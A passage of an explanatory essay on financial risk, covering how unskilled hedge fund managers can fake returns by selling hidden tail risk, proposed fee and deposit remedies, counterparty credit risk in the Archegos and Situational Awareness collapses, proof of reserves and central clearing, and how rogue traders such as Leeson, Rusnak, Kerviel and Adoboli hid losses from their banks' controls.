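The imitator chooses an event with price v = 1 − 1/x, or about 9 cents if x is 1.10. Then 1 − v = 1/x, and q = xw. If the event doesn't happen, the fund keeps all xw dollars, exactly matching the skilled manager. If it happens, the fund pays out everything.

At a fair price, the event has a probability of v, so the fund survives the year with probability 1 − v = 1/x. The imitator can repeat the trade every year with a new target, and the yearly chances multiply:

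$$P(\text{matching all } T \text{ years}) \ge \frac{1}{x_1 x_2 \cdots x_T}$$

The imitator may do even better, because option buyers often pay a little extra for insurance. Foster and Young show that, under standard assumptions about prices, the imitator can sell options that are less likely to pay out than their prices imply.

The proof assumes that the imitator can sell the options at a fair price, that investors see the fund's returns but not its positions, that fees depend only on those returns, and that the manager never has to pay a penalty. The imitator doesn't need to know how the skilled manager makes money. More frequent reports wouldn't help investors, because a year's excess return split into 365 daily steps still compounds to a factor of 1.10, which leaves the imitator's chance of surviving the year unchanged.

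An imitator can be sincere. Some managers sell options because they believe the market overestimates the chance of a crash. Foster and Young point out that if these managers are wrong, their investors are no better off than a con artist's investors.

### What the imitator earns

In Foster and Young's main example, a skilled manager runs a $100 million fund for ten years. The riskless rate is 5 percent, which multiplies the fund by 1.05 each year. The manager's skill multiplies it by a further 1.10, so the fund gains 15.5 percent a year before fees. In the first year the management fee is 2 percent of $115.5 million, or $2.31 million. The performance fee is 20 percent of the $10.5 million gained beyond the riskless return, or $2.1 million.

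An imitator has the same 38.6 percent chance of lasting all ten years as the gambling manager in the previous section. Foster and Young estimate that the skilled manager earns over $80 million in total, and that the imitator, who has no skill, earns over $40 million on average. They slightly overstate the fees by applying the 4.4 percent rate to the fund's value at the end of each year, although the rate is a share of its value at the start. Correcting this gives about $74 million for the skilled manager and $42 million for the imitator.

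If the imitator's fund survives, the imitator collects the full $74 million. If it collapses, the imitator still keeps the fees from earlier years, which average about $22 million. Investors have a 61 percent chance of losing everything they left in the fund. On average they end up with $110 million, compared with the $163 million they would have earned from riskless bonds.

### High-water marks

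Most hedge funds have a high-water mark, so the manager earns a performance fee only when the fund rises above its previous peak. The rule doesn't affect an imitator who keeps the fund in Treasury bills and sells options against them, because the fund reaches a new peak every year until it collapses.

High-water marks also give investors limited protection from ordinary managers. Ben-David, Birru and Rossi (2020), in *The Performance of Hedge Fund Performance Fees*, studied nearly 6,000 hedge funds from 1995 to 2016. The contracts set an average performance fee of 19 percent of profits, but investors as a group paid 49.6 percent, or $113.3 billion of the $228.2 billion they earned before fees. After management fees, they kept about 36 cents of each dollar the funds earned above the riskless rate.

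About half of the difference between 19 and 49.6 percent arises because investors can't subtract one fund's losses from another fund's gains. If an investor makes $10 million in one fund and loses $8 million in another, a 20 percent performance fee on the first fund's gain takes the entire $2 million net gain. In 2008 the funds together lost $147.1 billion before fees, yet investors paid $4.4 billion in performance fees to the managers who had done well.

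Most of the rest arises because the high-water mark helps only investors who stay. After a large loss, investors often withdraw their money, or the manager closes the fund. Either way, investors lose the right to recover their losses without paying another performance fee. Ben-David and colleagues found that fees on gains that later disappeared were slightly higher at funds that lost money over their lifetimes than at funds that made money.

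These figures are estimates, because the researchers had to work backwards from databases that report returns after fees. They also don't show how many of the managers were imitators, since an honest manager with volatile returns can collect the same fees. But an investor can't assume that a manager who has earned large performance fees has made money for clients over the long run.

### Postponing the bonus

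Investors could instead hold back the performance fee until the fund closes. In the ten-year example, a manager whose fund survives would then receive a final payment of $43.3 million. Foster and Young call this amount the imitator's expected bonus, but their formula leaves out the 38.6 percent chance that the fund survives. Including it reduces the expected bonus to $16.7 million.

Even so, postponing the bonus hardly reduces what the imitator expects to earn. The yearly management fees are worth another $24 million on average, for a total of about $41 million, compared with $42 million when investors pay the bonus every year. Money that the imitator would have taken out in yearly bonuses stays in the fund and grows at the faked rate, which makes up for the risk that the fund collapses before the bonus is paid. An impatient imitator would still find the contract less attractive because of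 the wait.

A clawback lets investors recover bonuses they have already paid if the fund later does badly. Even if they could recover every dollar, the imitator would be in much the same position as under a postponed bonus, keeping the money only if the fund lasts. In the published version of their work, *Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers*, Foster and Young (2010) find that imitators can still capture a substantial share of the fees under postponement, clawbacks or penalties.

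### Making the manager share the loss

Many investors like a manager to have money in the fund. Suppose the manager has to own $10 million of the fund's $100 million. Measured against the riskless bond, a skilled manager's stake grows to $25.9 million in ten years. An imitator's stake has a 38.6 percent chance of growing to the same amount and otherwise becomes worthless, so on average it is still worth $10 million and the imitator loses nothing by owning it. The imitator also earns fees on the other $90 million. A manager may also be able to cancel the stake's risk by trading derivatives privately.

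Most people would still hesitate to take a 61 percent chance of losing $10 million, however good the average outcome. Foster and Young reply that an imitator can spread the risk by starting several funds, apparently under separate management, and using a different event for each. With ten such funds, the chance that all of them collapse within ten years is less than 1 percent. This scheme seems possible but difficult, because the imitator would need to find investors for ten funds and hide who was behind them.

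A penalty for failure looks like a better deterrent. The manager might not be able to pay it after a collapse, so the investors ask for a deposit in advance and keep it in escrow, where it earns the riskless rate. Suppose the excess return is 10 percent, the contract lasts one year, and the manager earns a $2 million fee for succeeding. An imitator has a 10 in 11 chance of earning the fee and a 1 in 11 chance of losing the deposit, so the imitator's expected gain falls to zero when the deposit reaches $20 million.

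The skilled manager is certain to get the deposit back, but could have earned an extra 10 percent by investing it. On a $20 million deposit that costs $2 million, which is the whole fee, so the skilled manager also refuses to post it.

This isn't a coincidence. Let δ be the deposit, φ the fee and X the total excess growth over the life of the contract. The skilled manager accepts if the fee is more than the growth the deposit would have earned:

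$$\varphi > \delta (X - 1)$$

The imitator succeeds with probability 1/X, and accepts if the expected fee is more than the expected loss:

$$\frac{\varphi}{X} > \delta\left(1 - \frac{1}{X}\right)$$

Multiplying both sides of the second condition by X gives the first, so any deposit large enough to keep out imitators who care only about their average earnings also keeps out the skilled manager.

### Taxes and competition

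The two conditions match exactly only if nothing else affects what the deposit could have earned. Matsushima (2010) notes in *Incentives in Hedge Funds* that a skilled manager normally has to pay capital gains tax on personal investments. A 20 percent tax reduces the manager's extra return from 10 percent to 8 percent, so the manager accepts a deposit of up to $25 million for an after-tax fee of $2 million. The imitator has no real excess return to tax and still refuses at $20 million, so a deposit between $20 million and $25 million separates the two.

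Matsushima's result shows that Foster and Young's proof depends on there being no such tax, but I doubt it would help most investors. The range of suitable deposits is narrow, and finding it requires knowing both the excess return and the manager's tax rate. The range also disappears if the manager can avoid the tax, which is why Matsushima suggests treating heavy tax avoidance as a sign that a manager is unskilled.

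In *The Tried-Stone Scheme and a Million-Dollar Bet*, Lagziel and Lehrer (2016) widen the range of deposits that skilled managers would accept and imitators would refuse by making managers compete. Each manager pays a deposit into a common pool, and managers who do badly lose their deposits to those who do well. In the one-year example with one skilled manager and one imitator, the skilled manager gives up 10 percent on the deposit but has a 1 in 11 chance of winning the imitator's deposit, so the net cost is less than 1 percent. The skilled manager would accept a deposit of up to $220 million, while the imitator would still refuse one of $20 million. If only the skilled manager signs up, the scheme requires no deposit.

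The deposit scheme works only if returns can't exceed 100 percent in one period. Above that limit, a skilled manager could give up more in earnings by making a deposit than a second deposit of the same size could replace. Lagziel and Lehrer prove that no contract based on returns can separate two managers if one can more than double the money while the other loses everything. They also warn that tying up large deposits could have serious costs, and they don't present their scheme as a recommendation.

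### Managers who care about the future

In *The Economics of Hedge Funds*, Lan, Wang and Yang model a manager who has a profitable strategy and cares only about average earnings. This manager still reduces leverage after poor results, because closing the fund would end all future fees. Reputation can therefore discourage gambling, but it works best on skilled managers, who have the most future fees to lose.

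It can also have the opposite effect, because a better reputation brings in more money. In *Rewarding Trading Skills without Inducing Gambling* (2015), Makarov and Plantin study managers who can secretly gamble to make investors think they are more skilled. They allow any kind of gamble and find that hidden tail risk is best for the manager. The manager sells insurance against a disaster and adds random variation to the premium so investors can't work out what the trade was.

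Managers are more tempted to gamble when they are impatient, when good returns quickly convince investors, or when a skilled manager can handle much more money. "Fallen stars", who looked promising but then had disappointing returns, are especially likely to gamble. Makarov and Plantin find that a performance fee with a high-water mark doesn't encourage gambling if the amount of outside money is fixed. The high-water mark no longer generally solves the problem when investors add money after good returns and withdraw it after bad ones.

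The proposed solution is a long-term contract in which investors postpone payment and adjust both its date and the promised amount according to the manager's performance so far. They always keep the promised amount high enough that the manager wouldn't do better by leaving. The contract relies on a long enough record eventually showing the manager's true skill, even if a gamble misleads investors for a time.

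This is more promising than holding every bonus for ten years, but it addresses a somewhat different problem. It aims to stop gambling by managers who may have skill, while Foster and Young want to keep out people who have none. It may also take a long time, because the tests in the previous section could need decades to distinguish skill from hidden tail risk, and a contract can't produce the evidence any sooner.

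### Limiting the possible loss

*Hedge Fund Wizards* suggests that managers could guarantee a limit on losses, much as a carmaker offers a warranty. This would make imitation much harder. If a fund can lose at most 20 percent in a year, a fair gamble that gains 10 percent can succeed only two times in three, because the smaller loss has to happen more often to balance the gain. The chance of ten successful years in a row falls from 38.6 percent without the guarantee to 1.7 percent with it.

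But a guarantee protects investors only up to the amount of money behind it. To promise that a $100 million fund will lose no more than $20 million, the manager would need $80 million in escrow, which raises the same problem as penalties. The fund could limit losses more cheaply by restricting what the manager may trade, for example by requiring a protective option for every option sold. Somebody would then have to check the positions as well as the returns.

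Foster and Young think that skilled managers should want investors to have this kind of information. Imitators need very little money to start a fund, and if enough of them do, investors may stop trusting hedge funds and withdraw from the good ones too. Matsushima thinks it is too early to conclude that openness is the only solution, because in his model a tax can keep imitators out without changing how hedge funds work. A skilled manager who publishes every position may be easy to distinguish from an imitator, but competitors may then copy the strategy and make it unprofitable.

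## Why is it hard to know whether a counterparty can pay?

The investors in the previous section wanted the manager's deposit in advance because a penalty is worthless if the person who owes it has no money. The same problem comes up in any contract that leaves one side owing something later. Delivery-versus-payment protects both sides while they exchange shares for cash, but a loan or a derivative can run for years, and the lender has to judge at the outset whether the borrower will be able to pay.

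Banks usually measure this risk as an expected credit loss:

$$\text{expected loss} = PD \times EAD \times LGD$$

PD is the probability of default. EAD, the exposure at default, is the amount the borrower owes when it defaults. LGD, the loss given default, is the share of that amount the lender doesn't recover. Suppose a supplier ships $1 million of goods and gives the customer a year to pay. If the customer has a 2 percent chance of defaulting and the supplier would then recover 40 percent of the debt, the expected loss is 0.02 × $1,000,000 × 0.60 = $12,000. A supplier with many such customers can add $12,000 to each bill and break even.

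The supplier has to estimate all three numbers, which is hard because defaults are rare. Estimating a 2 percent yearly chance of default to within half a percentage point takes 784 years of data by Lo's method of counting past events. A credit-card company can collect that much data in one year by watching 784 similar customers, although recessions make customers default together. A bank with one very large and unusual client has too few similar customers to do this. The share lost is also uncertain, because it depends on what the borrower's assets will sell for after the borrower has failed.

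With derivatives, the exposure also changes every day. A new contract is often worth nothing to either side, so neither would lose anything if the other defaulted. If the market then moves in the bank's favour, the client owes the bank money, and the same move may also bankrupt the client. Bankers call this wrong-way risk, and multiplying averages hides it. Suppose that in 95 percent of years the market is calm, the client owes $500,000 and the chance of default is 1 percent. In the other 5 percent, the market crashes, the client owes $10 million and the chance of default is 21 percent. The average chance of default is 2 percent and the average exposure is $975,000. If the bank loses 60 percent of what it is owed in a default, multiplying these averages gives an expected loss of $11,700. Calculating the loss for each kind of year separately and then taking the weighted average gives $65,850,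 more than five times as much.

A good payment history is weak evidence that a counterparty can pay. Missing a payment usually lets the lenders end the contract and seize the collateral. A borrower in trouble will therefore spend its last cash, sell assets or borrow elsewhere to keep paying, so its record can look perfect until it defaults.

Lenders also tend to see only their own contracts. Suppose a fund with $10 million of capital borrows from five banks. Each bank finances a $10 million purchase of the same share and takes $2 million as margin. The fund now holds $50 million of the share, so a 20 percent fall would wipe out its capital, and all five banks would then try to sell at once. But each bank sees only a $10 million position, which looks cautious because the client has as much capital.

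### Archegos

Archegos Capital Management did something close to this. It was the family office of Bill Hwang, a former hedge fund manager, so it invested his own wealth and had to disclose less than a hedge fund. When it collapsed in March 2021, Credit Suisse, the bank behind XIV, lost about $5.5 billion. Most of this account comes from Credit Suisse's *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021), which the bank hired a law firm to produce and then published.

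Archegos made most of its bets at Credit Suisse through total return swaps, contracts that pass on a share's gains and losses without ownership. Suppose a client wants exposure to $25,000 of a share and posts $5,000 as initial margin. The bank promises to pay the client any rise in the share's value, and the client promises to pay the bank any fall, plus interest. The bank normally buys $25,000 of the share itself, so that its gains or losses on the share offset what it owes or receives on the swap. But if the client defaults, the bank is left holding the shares in a falling market, with only the margin to cover its loss.

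The two sides settle up as the price moves. If the share rises to $30,000, the client can collect $5,000 in cash, called variation margin, and may use it to open more swaps. At Credit Suisse, the initial margin on Archegos's swaps stayed at its original dollar amount, so it covered a smaller percentage of the position as the shares rose. In this example, it would fall from 20 percent to 16.7 percent.

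Until 2019, Archegos posted an average margin of 20 percent on its swaps with Credit Suisse. That year it asked for better terms, pointing out that another bank required less, and Credit Suisse cut the rate to 7.5 percent. The lower rate was defensible at the time, because the swaps were mostly bets that shares would fall and partly offset the shares Archegos held in another account. Within a year Archegos had turned the swaps into bets that shares would rise, but the bank did not raise the rate. By September 2020 the average margin was 5.9 percent. The bank could have demanded more at three days' notice, but its managers were afraid of losing the client.

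The bank's own risk measures had been over their limits for months. One measure of potential losses from an Archegos default had a limit of $20 million and stood at nearly $530 million in August 2020. A stress test with a limit of $250 million showed potential losses of more than $800 million. Managers in the business then persuaded the risk department to use a milder test, which Archegos also failed. These tests assumed that the whole market would fall together, so Archegos's results improved when it added bets against share indexes. But those bets did little to protect the bank when Archegos's few favourite shares fell by themselves.

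In September 2020, a committee of senior executives discussed Archegos. The head of the business's own risk unit, who had worked in sales, told them that the client had never missed a margin call, even in that spring's turbulent markets. Archegos first missed one six months later.

Shares in the media company ViacomCBS, Archegos's largest position, fell 6.7 percent on 22 March 2021 and kept falling. On 24 March Archegos paid Credit Suisse a margin call of more than $175 million, but told the bank that evening that it could not meet the next day's calls, which came to over $2.8 billion. On the night of 25 March Archegos told its banks that it had $120 billion of positions and only $9 billion to $10 billion of capital, and asked them to hold off while it sold slowly. They refused, and Credit Suisse declared it in default on 26 March. The banks together lost about $10 billion, according to Hetzner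 (2021). Caixin Global's *Incompetence Caused Archegos Bust That Wiped Billions From Chinese Edtech Firms* (2021) names Nomura and Morgan Stanley among the other banks involved.

Credit Suisse had about $20 billion of the positions on its books, a sixth of the total. It couldn't look up the rest, because swaps of this kind were exempt from public reporting. In February 2021 Archegos told the bank's credit department that it had $6.6 billion in cash and spare margin elsewhere. The investigators thought Archegos had probably deceived the bank about its positions. In July 2024 a New York jury convicted Hwang of fraud and market manipulation.

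The deception explains only part of the loss. In December 2020 Archegos disclosed that its five largest positions were worth 175 percent of its capital. A credit analyst at the bank guessed that Archegos held the same shares at other banks, and warned colleagues that it might have to sell everything if those banks also raised their margins. The investigators concluded that the bank had ample information to act. In February 2021 the bank's software team calculated that applying the margin rules for Archegos's ordinary share account to its swaps would require another $3 billion of margin. The bank asked for $750 million and accepted $500 million, most of which it was already holding as spare margin. In the eight days from 11 March it paid $2.4 billion of variation margin back to Archegos.

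In August 2020, engineers proposed a $150,000 software change that would have let Credit Suisse periodically raise margins on long swaps. *Archegos report details margin failings at Credit Suisse*, an article from the trade publication Risk.net, suggests that this change and wider use of adjustable margins could have saved the bank $3 billion. But Archegos would have had to agree, and it ignored the bank's February 2021 proposal for adjustable margins.

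### Situational Awareness

The hedge fund Situational Awareness, which nearly failed in July 2026, was much more open about its leverage. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, started it in 2024 and named it after his widely read essay predicting rapid progress in AI. The fund bought shares in chipmakers and other suppliers to the AI industry, and bet against software companies that AI might replace. It told investors it had gained 439 percent after fees in the first half of 2026, according to Protos' *Former FTX member Leopold Aschenbrenner’s $20B AI fund blows up* (2026).

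One of the fund's investor documents set "no limits" on its leverage, according to a New York Times article republished by Business Standard as *Inside the meltdown of an AI wunderkind's high-flying hedge fund*. The Israeli newspaper Globes' *צדו אותו* puts its borrowing at about $3 for each dollar of capital, and sometimes more. At that level, a 25 percent fall in everything the fund owned would have wiped out its capital. Goldman Sachs lent to it but watched it closely for this reason. Barclays and Jefferies turned it down, Jefferies because of concerns about how it hedged, according to Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch* (2026). A hedge should gain when the main bet loses, but the fund's bets against software companies were in effect a second bet on AI, so both could lose money together.

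Morrow and Towfighi report in *The market's big AI doubts are exposing the riskiest players* that an index of chip shares fell by more than 20 percent in July, while the software shares the fund had bet against began to rise. The fund's lenders demanded more collateral, so it sold shares to raise the cash. Other traders noticed and bet against its remaining holdings. After Goldman demanded repayment of some loans, the fund tried to get rid of roughly $20 billion of stocks in 30 hours. On 29 July it offered its $5 billion stake in the AI company Anthropic at a 20 percent discount to any buyer who could commit within 12 hours.

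The next morning, about 20 minutes before American markets opened, it instead sold most of its public shares to the hedge fund Citadel. Bloomberg reported that Citadel paid about 10 percent less than the market price. The selling fund lost 67 percent in July.

In August the SEC subpoenaed banks that had worked with the fund. Reuters' *US SEC subpoenas Wall Street lenders over Situational Awareness meltdown, source says* (2026) reports that the agency asked about the timing of the trades that triggered the margin calls and about the banks' communications with the fund over leverage. The subpoenas don't imply wrongdoing, and Bloomberg's *SEC subpoenas Wall Street banks over Situational Awareness* (2026) adds that an inquiry can end without enforcement action. The fund said it would cooperate.

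Situational Awareness's lenders knew that the fund was concentrated and heavily in debt, and nothing reported so far shows that it misled them. But each lender had to guess when the others would demand their money, how far prices would fall once traders spotted a forced seller, and whether anybody would buy such a large portfolio overnight. An investor familiar with the deal told Reuters that only a few firms could have taken on that much risk. The sale raised enough to repay the banks, so the loss fell on the fund's investors. If Citadel had refused to buy, the banks might have borne some of it.

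News reports differ widely on the fund's size, partly because they count different things. The smallest figure covers only the positions the fund had to list in a public filing. Singh (2026), in *AI hedge fund back in market after near-collapse, bets on tech stocks*, points out that these are not the same as the fund's total assets.

| Amount | What it describes | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| About $100 billion | Positions at the peak, including borrowed money | Globes |
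| Over $45 billion | Assets under management in early July | Globes |
| About $30 billion | The fund at the start of July | Business Standard |
| Over $20 billion | Assets under management before the crisis | Hedgeweek |
| $16 billion | Public shares before the sale | Reuters |
| About $15 billion | Assets after the sale | Globes |
| About $8 billion | What remained just after the sale | Business Standard |
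| Over $10 billion | Assets in November | Hedgeweek |
| $1.58 billion | Positions in the public filing for 30 September | Singh |

A 67 percent loss turns $45 billion into about $15 billion and $30 billion into about $10 billion, so the high estimates are consistent with each other, and so are the lower ones. The lower ones are probably closer to the truth. With $3 borrowed for each dollar of capital, $100 billion of positions would need $25 billion of capital. The figure of "over $10 billion" in November also fits a starting figure of about $30 billion, unless investors have withdrawn a lot since. The percentages are more reliable than these amounts because they come from the fund's letters to its investors.

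The latest of those letters puts the loss for the whole third quarter at 65 percent after fees, but the fund was still up 88.5 percent for the year to September, according to Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel* (2026). IBTimes UK's *AI Hedge Fund Lost 65% in One Quarter* (2026) explains both figures with an example in which £100 grew to £539 by June and then shrank to about £189. Somebody who invested at the end of June lost 65 percent. These results don't include the further fall in AI shares in October. By November JPMorgan had withdrawn its lending, and Aschenbrenner was talking to other banks about borrowing again.

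### Proof of reserves

If nobody else can see a borrower's whole balance sheet, the borrower could publish it. Cryptocurrency exchanges tried a version of this after FTX, one of the largest, went bankrupt in November 2022. FTX held coins for its customers and had secretly passed billions of dollars of their money to a trading firm owned by its founder. Other exchanges tried to reassure their own customers with what they call proof of reserves.

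The exchange publishes a list of its blockchain addresses and proves that it controls them, usually by signing a message with each address's private key. Anyone can then add up the coins at those addresses. To show what it owes, the exchange puts all its customers' balances into a Merkle tree, the structure that Bitcoin uses for the transactions in a block, with a running total added at each step. Each customer gets a short proof that their balance is in the total. If the coins are worth more than the total, the exchange seems able to pay everyone.

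An exchange can prove that it controls coins more convincingly than it can prove how much it owes customers. Even so, it may not own the coins free of debt, since it may have borrowed them for the day or pledged them to a lender. Proof of the total owed is weaker because it depends on customers checking that their balances are included. If an exchange leaves out 20 large accounts and each owner has a 5 percent chance of checking, there is a 36 percent chance that none of them will check. Newer versions of the proof use cryptography to stop an exchange from reducing the total by inventing accounts with negative balances, but they still depend on customers checking.

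The biggest gap in a proof-of-reserves test is that it leaves out what the exchange owes to anyone other than its customers. Suppose an exchange holds $1.05 billion of coins against $1 billion of customer balances, so it passes the test with $50 million to spare. If it also owes a bank $300 million and has no other assets, it is $250 million short, and no blockchain records the loan. In March 2023 the American audit regulator, the PCAOB, warned that proof-of-reserves reports are not audits and that investors shouldn't rely on them to conclude that an exchange can meet its liabilities.

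### Margin and central clearing

Lenders can't be sure a borrower will be able to pay, so they try to depend less on whether it can. If a client settles its losses every day and the bank can sell the position within a week of a default, the bank needs to know how far the price could fall in that week, not whether the client will be solvent in two years. If a $100 million position falls 12 percent before the bank can sell it, a 20 percent margin covers the loss, but a 7.5 percent margin leaves the bank $4.5 million short.

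This question is much smaller, but it is also about a rare large loss, which past prices may not predict well. The price depends partly on how many others are selling, which is why Archegos's banks lost so much. Raising margins can also cause the default it is meant to protect against, by forcing the client to sell into a falling market. And margin only helps if the collateral exists and the borrower hasn't also pledged it to someone else.

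Central clearing goes further, because the central counterparty is on the other side of all a member's cleared trades and can net them to a single amount. Unlike Archegos's banks, it can see all of those trades together and set the margin accordingly. It can't see the member's other debts or trades made elsewhere. Archegos's swaps were private contracts with each bank, so no central counterparty had the total.

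If a member defaults, the central counterparty covers the loss in a fixed order. Suppose closing the member's positions costs $500 million. The member's own margin covers the first $350 million, and its contribution to a shared default fund covers the next $50 million. The central counterparty then puts in $20 million of its own capital, and the surviving members' contributions to the fund cover the remaining $80 million. The international standard requires enough money to survive the default of the largest member, or of the two largest for some central counterparties, in extreme but plausible conditions, so the amount required depends on someone's judgment of what is plausible.

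In September 2018 a Norwegian electricity trader, Einar Aas, defaulted at Nasdaq's clearing house in Stockholm after the gap between Nordic and German power prices moved sharply against him. Closing his positions cost €114 million more than the collateral he had posted. Nasdaq paid €7 million of this and the other members paid €107 million, including members that had never chosen to trade with him. They then had to refill the default fund.

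## How did rogue traders get past trade confirmation and settlement?

Archegos's banks couldn't see the bets their client had made elsewhere, and some banks have missed bets made by their own employees. A rogue trader is an employee who takes large risks without permission and hides them from the employer, often by recording trades that don't exist.

Suppose a trader is allowed to hold only matched positions, in which a gain on one side offsets a loss on the other. The trader buys $1 billion of share-index futures on an exchange, then records an invented sale of $1 billion of similar futures to a bank that knows nothing about it. The employer's risk system adds the two together and shows no exposure. If the index falls by 5 percent, the real futures lose $50 million, the invented sale shows a gain of $50 million, and the trader reports no loss.

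The real purchase passes trade confirmation and settlement, but the invented sale can't, because somebody should eventually ask the other bank to confirm or pay for it, and that bank will reply that it has no such trade. The trader therefore invents trades that nobody will ask about for weeks, and cancels or replaces each one before anybody does.

Cash is harder to fake. The exchange demands $50 million for the real loss, and the trader can't pay it with an invented gain, so they also need a source of real money.

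Banks try to prevent rogue trading by dividing the work. The front office trades, the back office confirms and settles the trades, and the middle office measures risk and profit. Four traders got around this division in different ways.

### Nick Leeson at Barings

Nick Leeson was both general manager and head trader of the Singapore futures business of Barings, a London merchant bank, so the people who settled his trades worked for him. He was authorised to arbitrage futures on the Nikkei 225, an index of Japanese shares, between the Singapore and Osaka exchanges. When their prices differed, he could buy the cheaper contract and sell the more expensive one, which carries little risk if the two positions match.

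From 1992 Leeson also bet on the direction of Japanese markets, and hid these trades in account 88888. *Not Just One Man*, a case study that takes its figures from the Board of Banking Supervision's *Report into the collapse of Barings Bank* (1995), explains how. He had a consultant remove the account from the daily reports to London. He then traded between this account and Barings' own arbitrage accounts, and told the settlement staff to change the prices. On 20 January 1995, for example, he bought 6,984 Nikkei contracts for account 88888 at 18,950 on the exchange, but the average price in Barings' books was 19,019. Each contract was worth ¥500 times the index, so the change moved about ¥240 million of profit into the arbitrage account and left an equal loss in account 88888.

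On 24 February the managers in London thought Barings had sold 30,112 contracts in Singapore to balance its purchases in Osaka. Excluding trades between its own accounts, Barings had actually bought 21,928, which added to the risk in Osaka.

Leeson had also sold more than 37,000 straddles, although he wasn't allowed to sell options. A straddle is a put and a call with the same strike and expiry date, so its seller profits only if the index stays close to the strike. Most of his strikes were between 18,500 and 20,000. On 17 January an earthquake hit Kobe, and within a week the Nikkei had fallen to 17,950. Leeson bought more futures, perhaps to push the market back up. By 22 February account 88888 held about 61,000 contracts, so each further fall of 1,000 points cost about ¥30 billion.

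Barings' hidden loss grew from £208 million at the end of 1994 to £827 million by 27 February 1995, when the bank had collapsed. Closing the positions raised it to £927 million, according to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995), while the group's recorded capital was only about £350 million.

The exchange always had a true record of the Singapore trades, and Leeson could meet its margin calls only with money from London. Barings sent the money without comparing his requests with any known trading position. According to Hansard (1995), the Chancellor of the Exchequer told Parliament that the managers seemed to have thought they were lending the money to clients. They never asked why they were apparently lending more than £300 million to clients who had put up only about £31 million of collateral.

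Yet WatersTechnology's *Report Reveals Baring's Contac System Delivered Details Of Leeson's Trades* reports that details of the margin calls reached Barings' securities company every day. The Independent reported that on 5 January the exchange asked Barings about a $100 million discrepancy in the margin for account 88888. Nobody independent of Leeson compared this third-party record with his reports.

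Internal auditors warned in August 1994 that the trader's two roles were "an excessive concentration of powers". They recommended that he give up four duties, including supervision of the back office. A regional manager told the auditors that the trader would do so immediately, but the trader kept all four.

### John Rusnak at Allfirst

John Rusnak traded currencies in Baltimore for Allfirst, a subsidiary of Allied Irish Banks. He lost heavily on the yen in about 1997 and began to invent options trades. The *Report to the Boards of Allied Irish Banks* (2002) describes his method. The bank hired a law firm, Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz, and a consultancy, Promontory Financial Group, to write it.

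Suppose Rusnak recorded two fake trades with a bank in Tokyo, selling it a yen put for $20 million and buying one with the same strike for the same price. The premiums cancelled out, so no cash had to move. The option he sold expired that day, while the one he bought lasted about a month. By the evening, Allfirst's books contained a $20 million asset that had cost nothing, which hid $20 million of real losses. When the second option was due to expire, he replaced it with another.

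An options expert would have seen that the trades made no sense. A month-long option should cost more than a one-day option with the same strike, and the supposed buyer in Tokyo had let a very valuable option expire unused. But a clerk who knew nothing about options could also have exposed the scheme by calling the supposed buyer to confirm the trades.

Allfirst's official policy was to confirm every trade. Rusnak apparently persuaded the employee responsible that these pairs didn't need it because no net cash changed hands. Confirming them would also have meant calling Asia in the middle of the night. In August 2000 the internal auditors checked the confirmations for 25 transactions, but only one was a currency option, and it was genuine. About half of the 63 currency options on the books were invented, so checking five would have given the auditors a better than 95 percent chance of finding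 a fake.

Other staff relied on Rusnak's data. Exchange rates reached the back office through his computer, reportedly because Allfirst wouldn't pay $10,000 for a separate feed. The employee who calculated value at risk used a spreadsheet that included Rusnak's figures for late trades. Nobody compared those figures with the next day's records. In one three-month sample, Rusnak used false figures on 52 of 58 days.

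Rusnak still needed cash, so in 2001 he sold five real options for a total of $300 million. Each was almost certain to require a large repayment, which made it more like a loan than a bet. He then recorded false repurchases of the options to take these debts off the books.

In December 2001 a back-office supervisor at Allfirst noticed two option trades without confirmations and told an employee to obtain them. On 30 January 2002 he found that the employee still wasn't obtaining confirmations and that twelve trades were unconfirmed. The employee called the Asian banks that night. The banks said they had no such options on their books, or never traded them at all. The trader, Rusnak, then produced twelve written confirmations, which he had forged and stored in a computer file called "fake docs". Rusnak didn't come to work on 4 February. The loss was $691.2 million, and every trade that Allfirst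 had recorded with 19 Asian counterparties was invented.

### Jérôme Kerviel at Société Générale

The French bank Société Générale did have a separate back office that confirmed trades, but Jérôme Kerviel got around it by choosing trades that it wouldn't confirm for some time. His job was to trade and hedge products that gave clients leveraged bets on shares and indexes. From 2005 he also took his own bets and hid them behind invented trades. *Mission Green* (2008), a report by the bank's internal inspectors, describes these trades in detail.

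Many of the invented trades had a start date far in the future. Banks normally confirmed such trades only a few days before that date, so Kerviel could cancel each one before it was confirmed and enter another. The inspectors found 947 trades that he had entered and then cancelled to hide his positions. For some, he entered a placeholder such as "pending" instead of a real counterparty.

He also had to hide profits. By the end of 2007 his unauthorised trading had made about €1.5 billion, far more than anyone in his job could earn. One way to hide a gain was to invent a loss of the same size. On 1 March 2007, for example, he recorded a purchase of 2,266,500 shares in the solar company SolarWorld at €63 and a sale of the same number at €53. This produced a false loss of €22.7 million and left no open position.

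Between 2 and 18 January 2008, Kerviel built up €49 billion of bets that share indexes would rise. The bank discovered them on 20 January and closed them over the next three days, losing €6.4 billion. The profit from 2007 reduced the total loss to €4.9 billion.

Kerviel's trades had set off 93 alerts, according to *Kerviel acted alone, SG report finds*. The inspectors concluded that control staff had mostly followed their procedures, but that these didn't cover cancelled trades, delayed start dates or very large positions that appeared to offset each other. When someone questioned a trade, Kerviel often cancelled or changed it, which seemed to solve the problem. On seven occasions, he supported his explanations with forged emails. A check on how much capital the bank needed to cover possible defaults by its counterparties finally exposed him. The invented trades made his market risk look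 smaller, but on paper they also meant that counterparties owed the bank money.

Kerviel insisted that his superiors knew what he was doing, which they denied, Mediapart reports. The inspectors found that neither his managers nor his colleagues knew about his method or the size of his positions, though the inspectors suspected a trading assistant of helping him and left that question to the courts. The inspectors were acting for his employer, so they weren't neutral. In 2016 a French appeal court held Kerviel only partly responsible for the loss and reduced the damages he owed from €4.9 billion to €1 million.

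### Kweku Adoboli at UBS

Kweku Adoboli worked in London for the Swiss bank UBS, on a desk that traded exchange-traded funds (funds that investors can buy and sell like shares). In the summer of 2011 he made large unauthorised bets on share-index futures. That September, UBS announced that he had offset them in its systems with invented fund trades due to settle later than usual. The method closely resembled Kerviel's, which Société Générale had described publicly three years earlier.

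The bank lost $2.3 billion, most of it in about three months, although prosecutors said the concealment had begun in 2008. Adoboli confessed on 14 September 2011, after control staff questioned him about his positions. In 2012, a London court sentenced him to seven years in prison.

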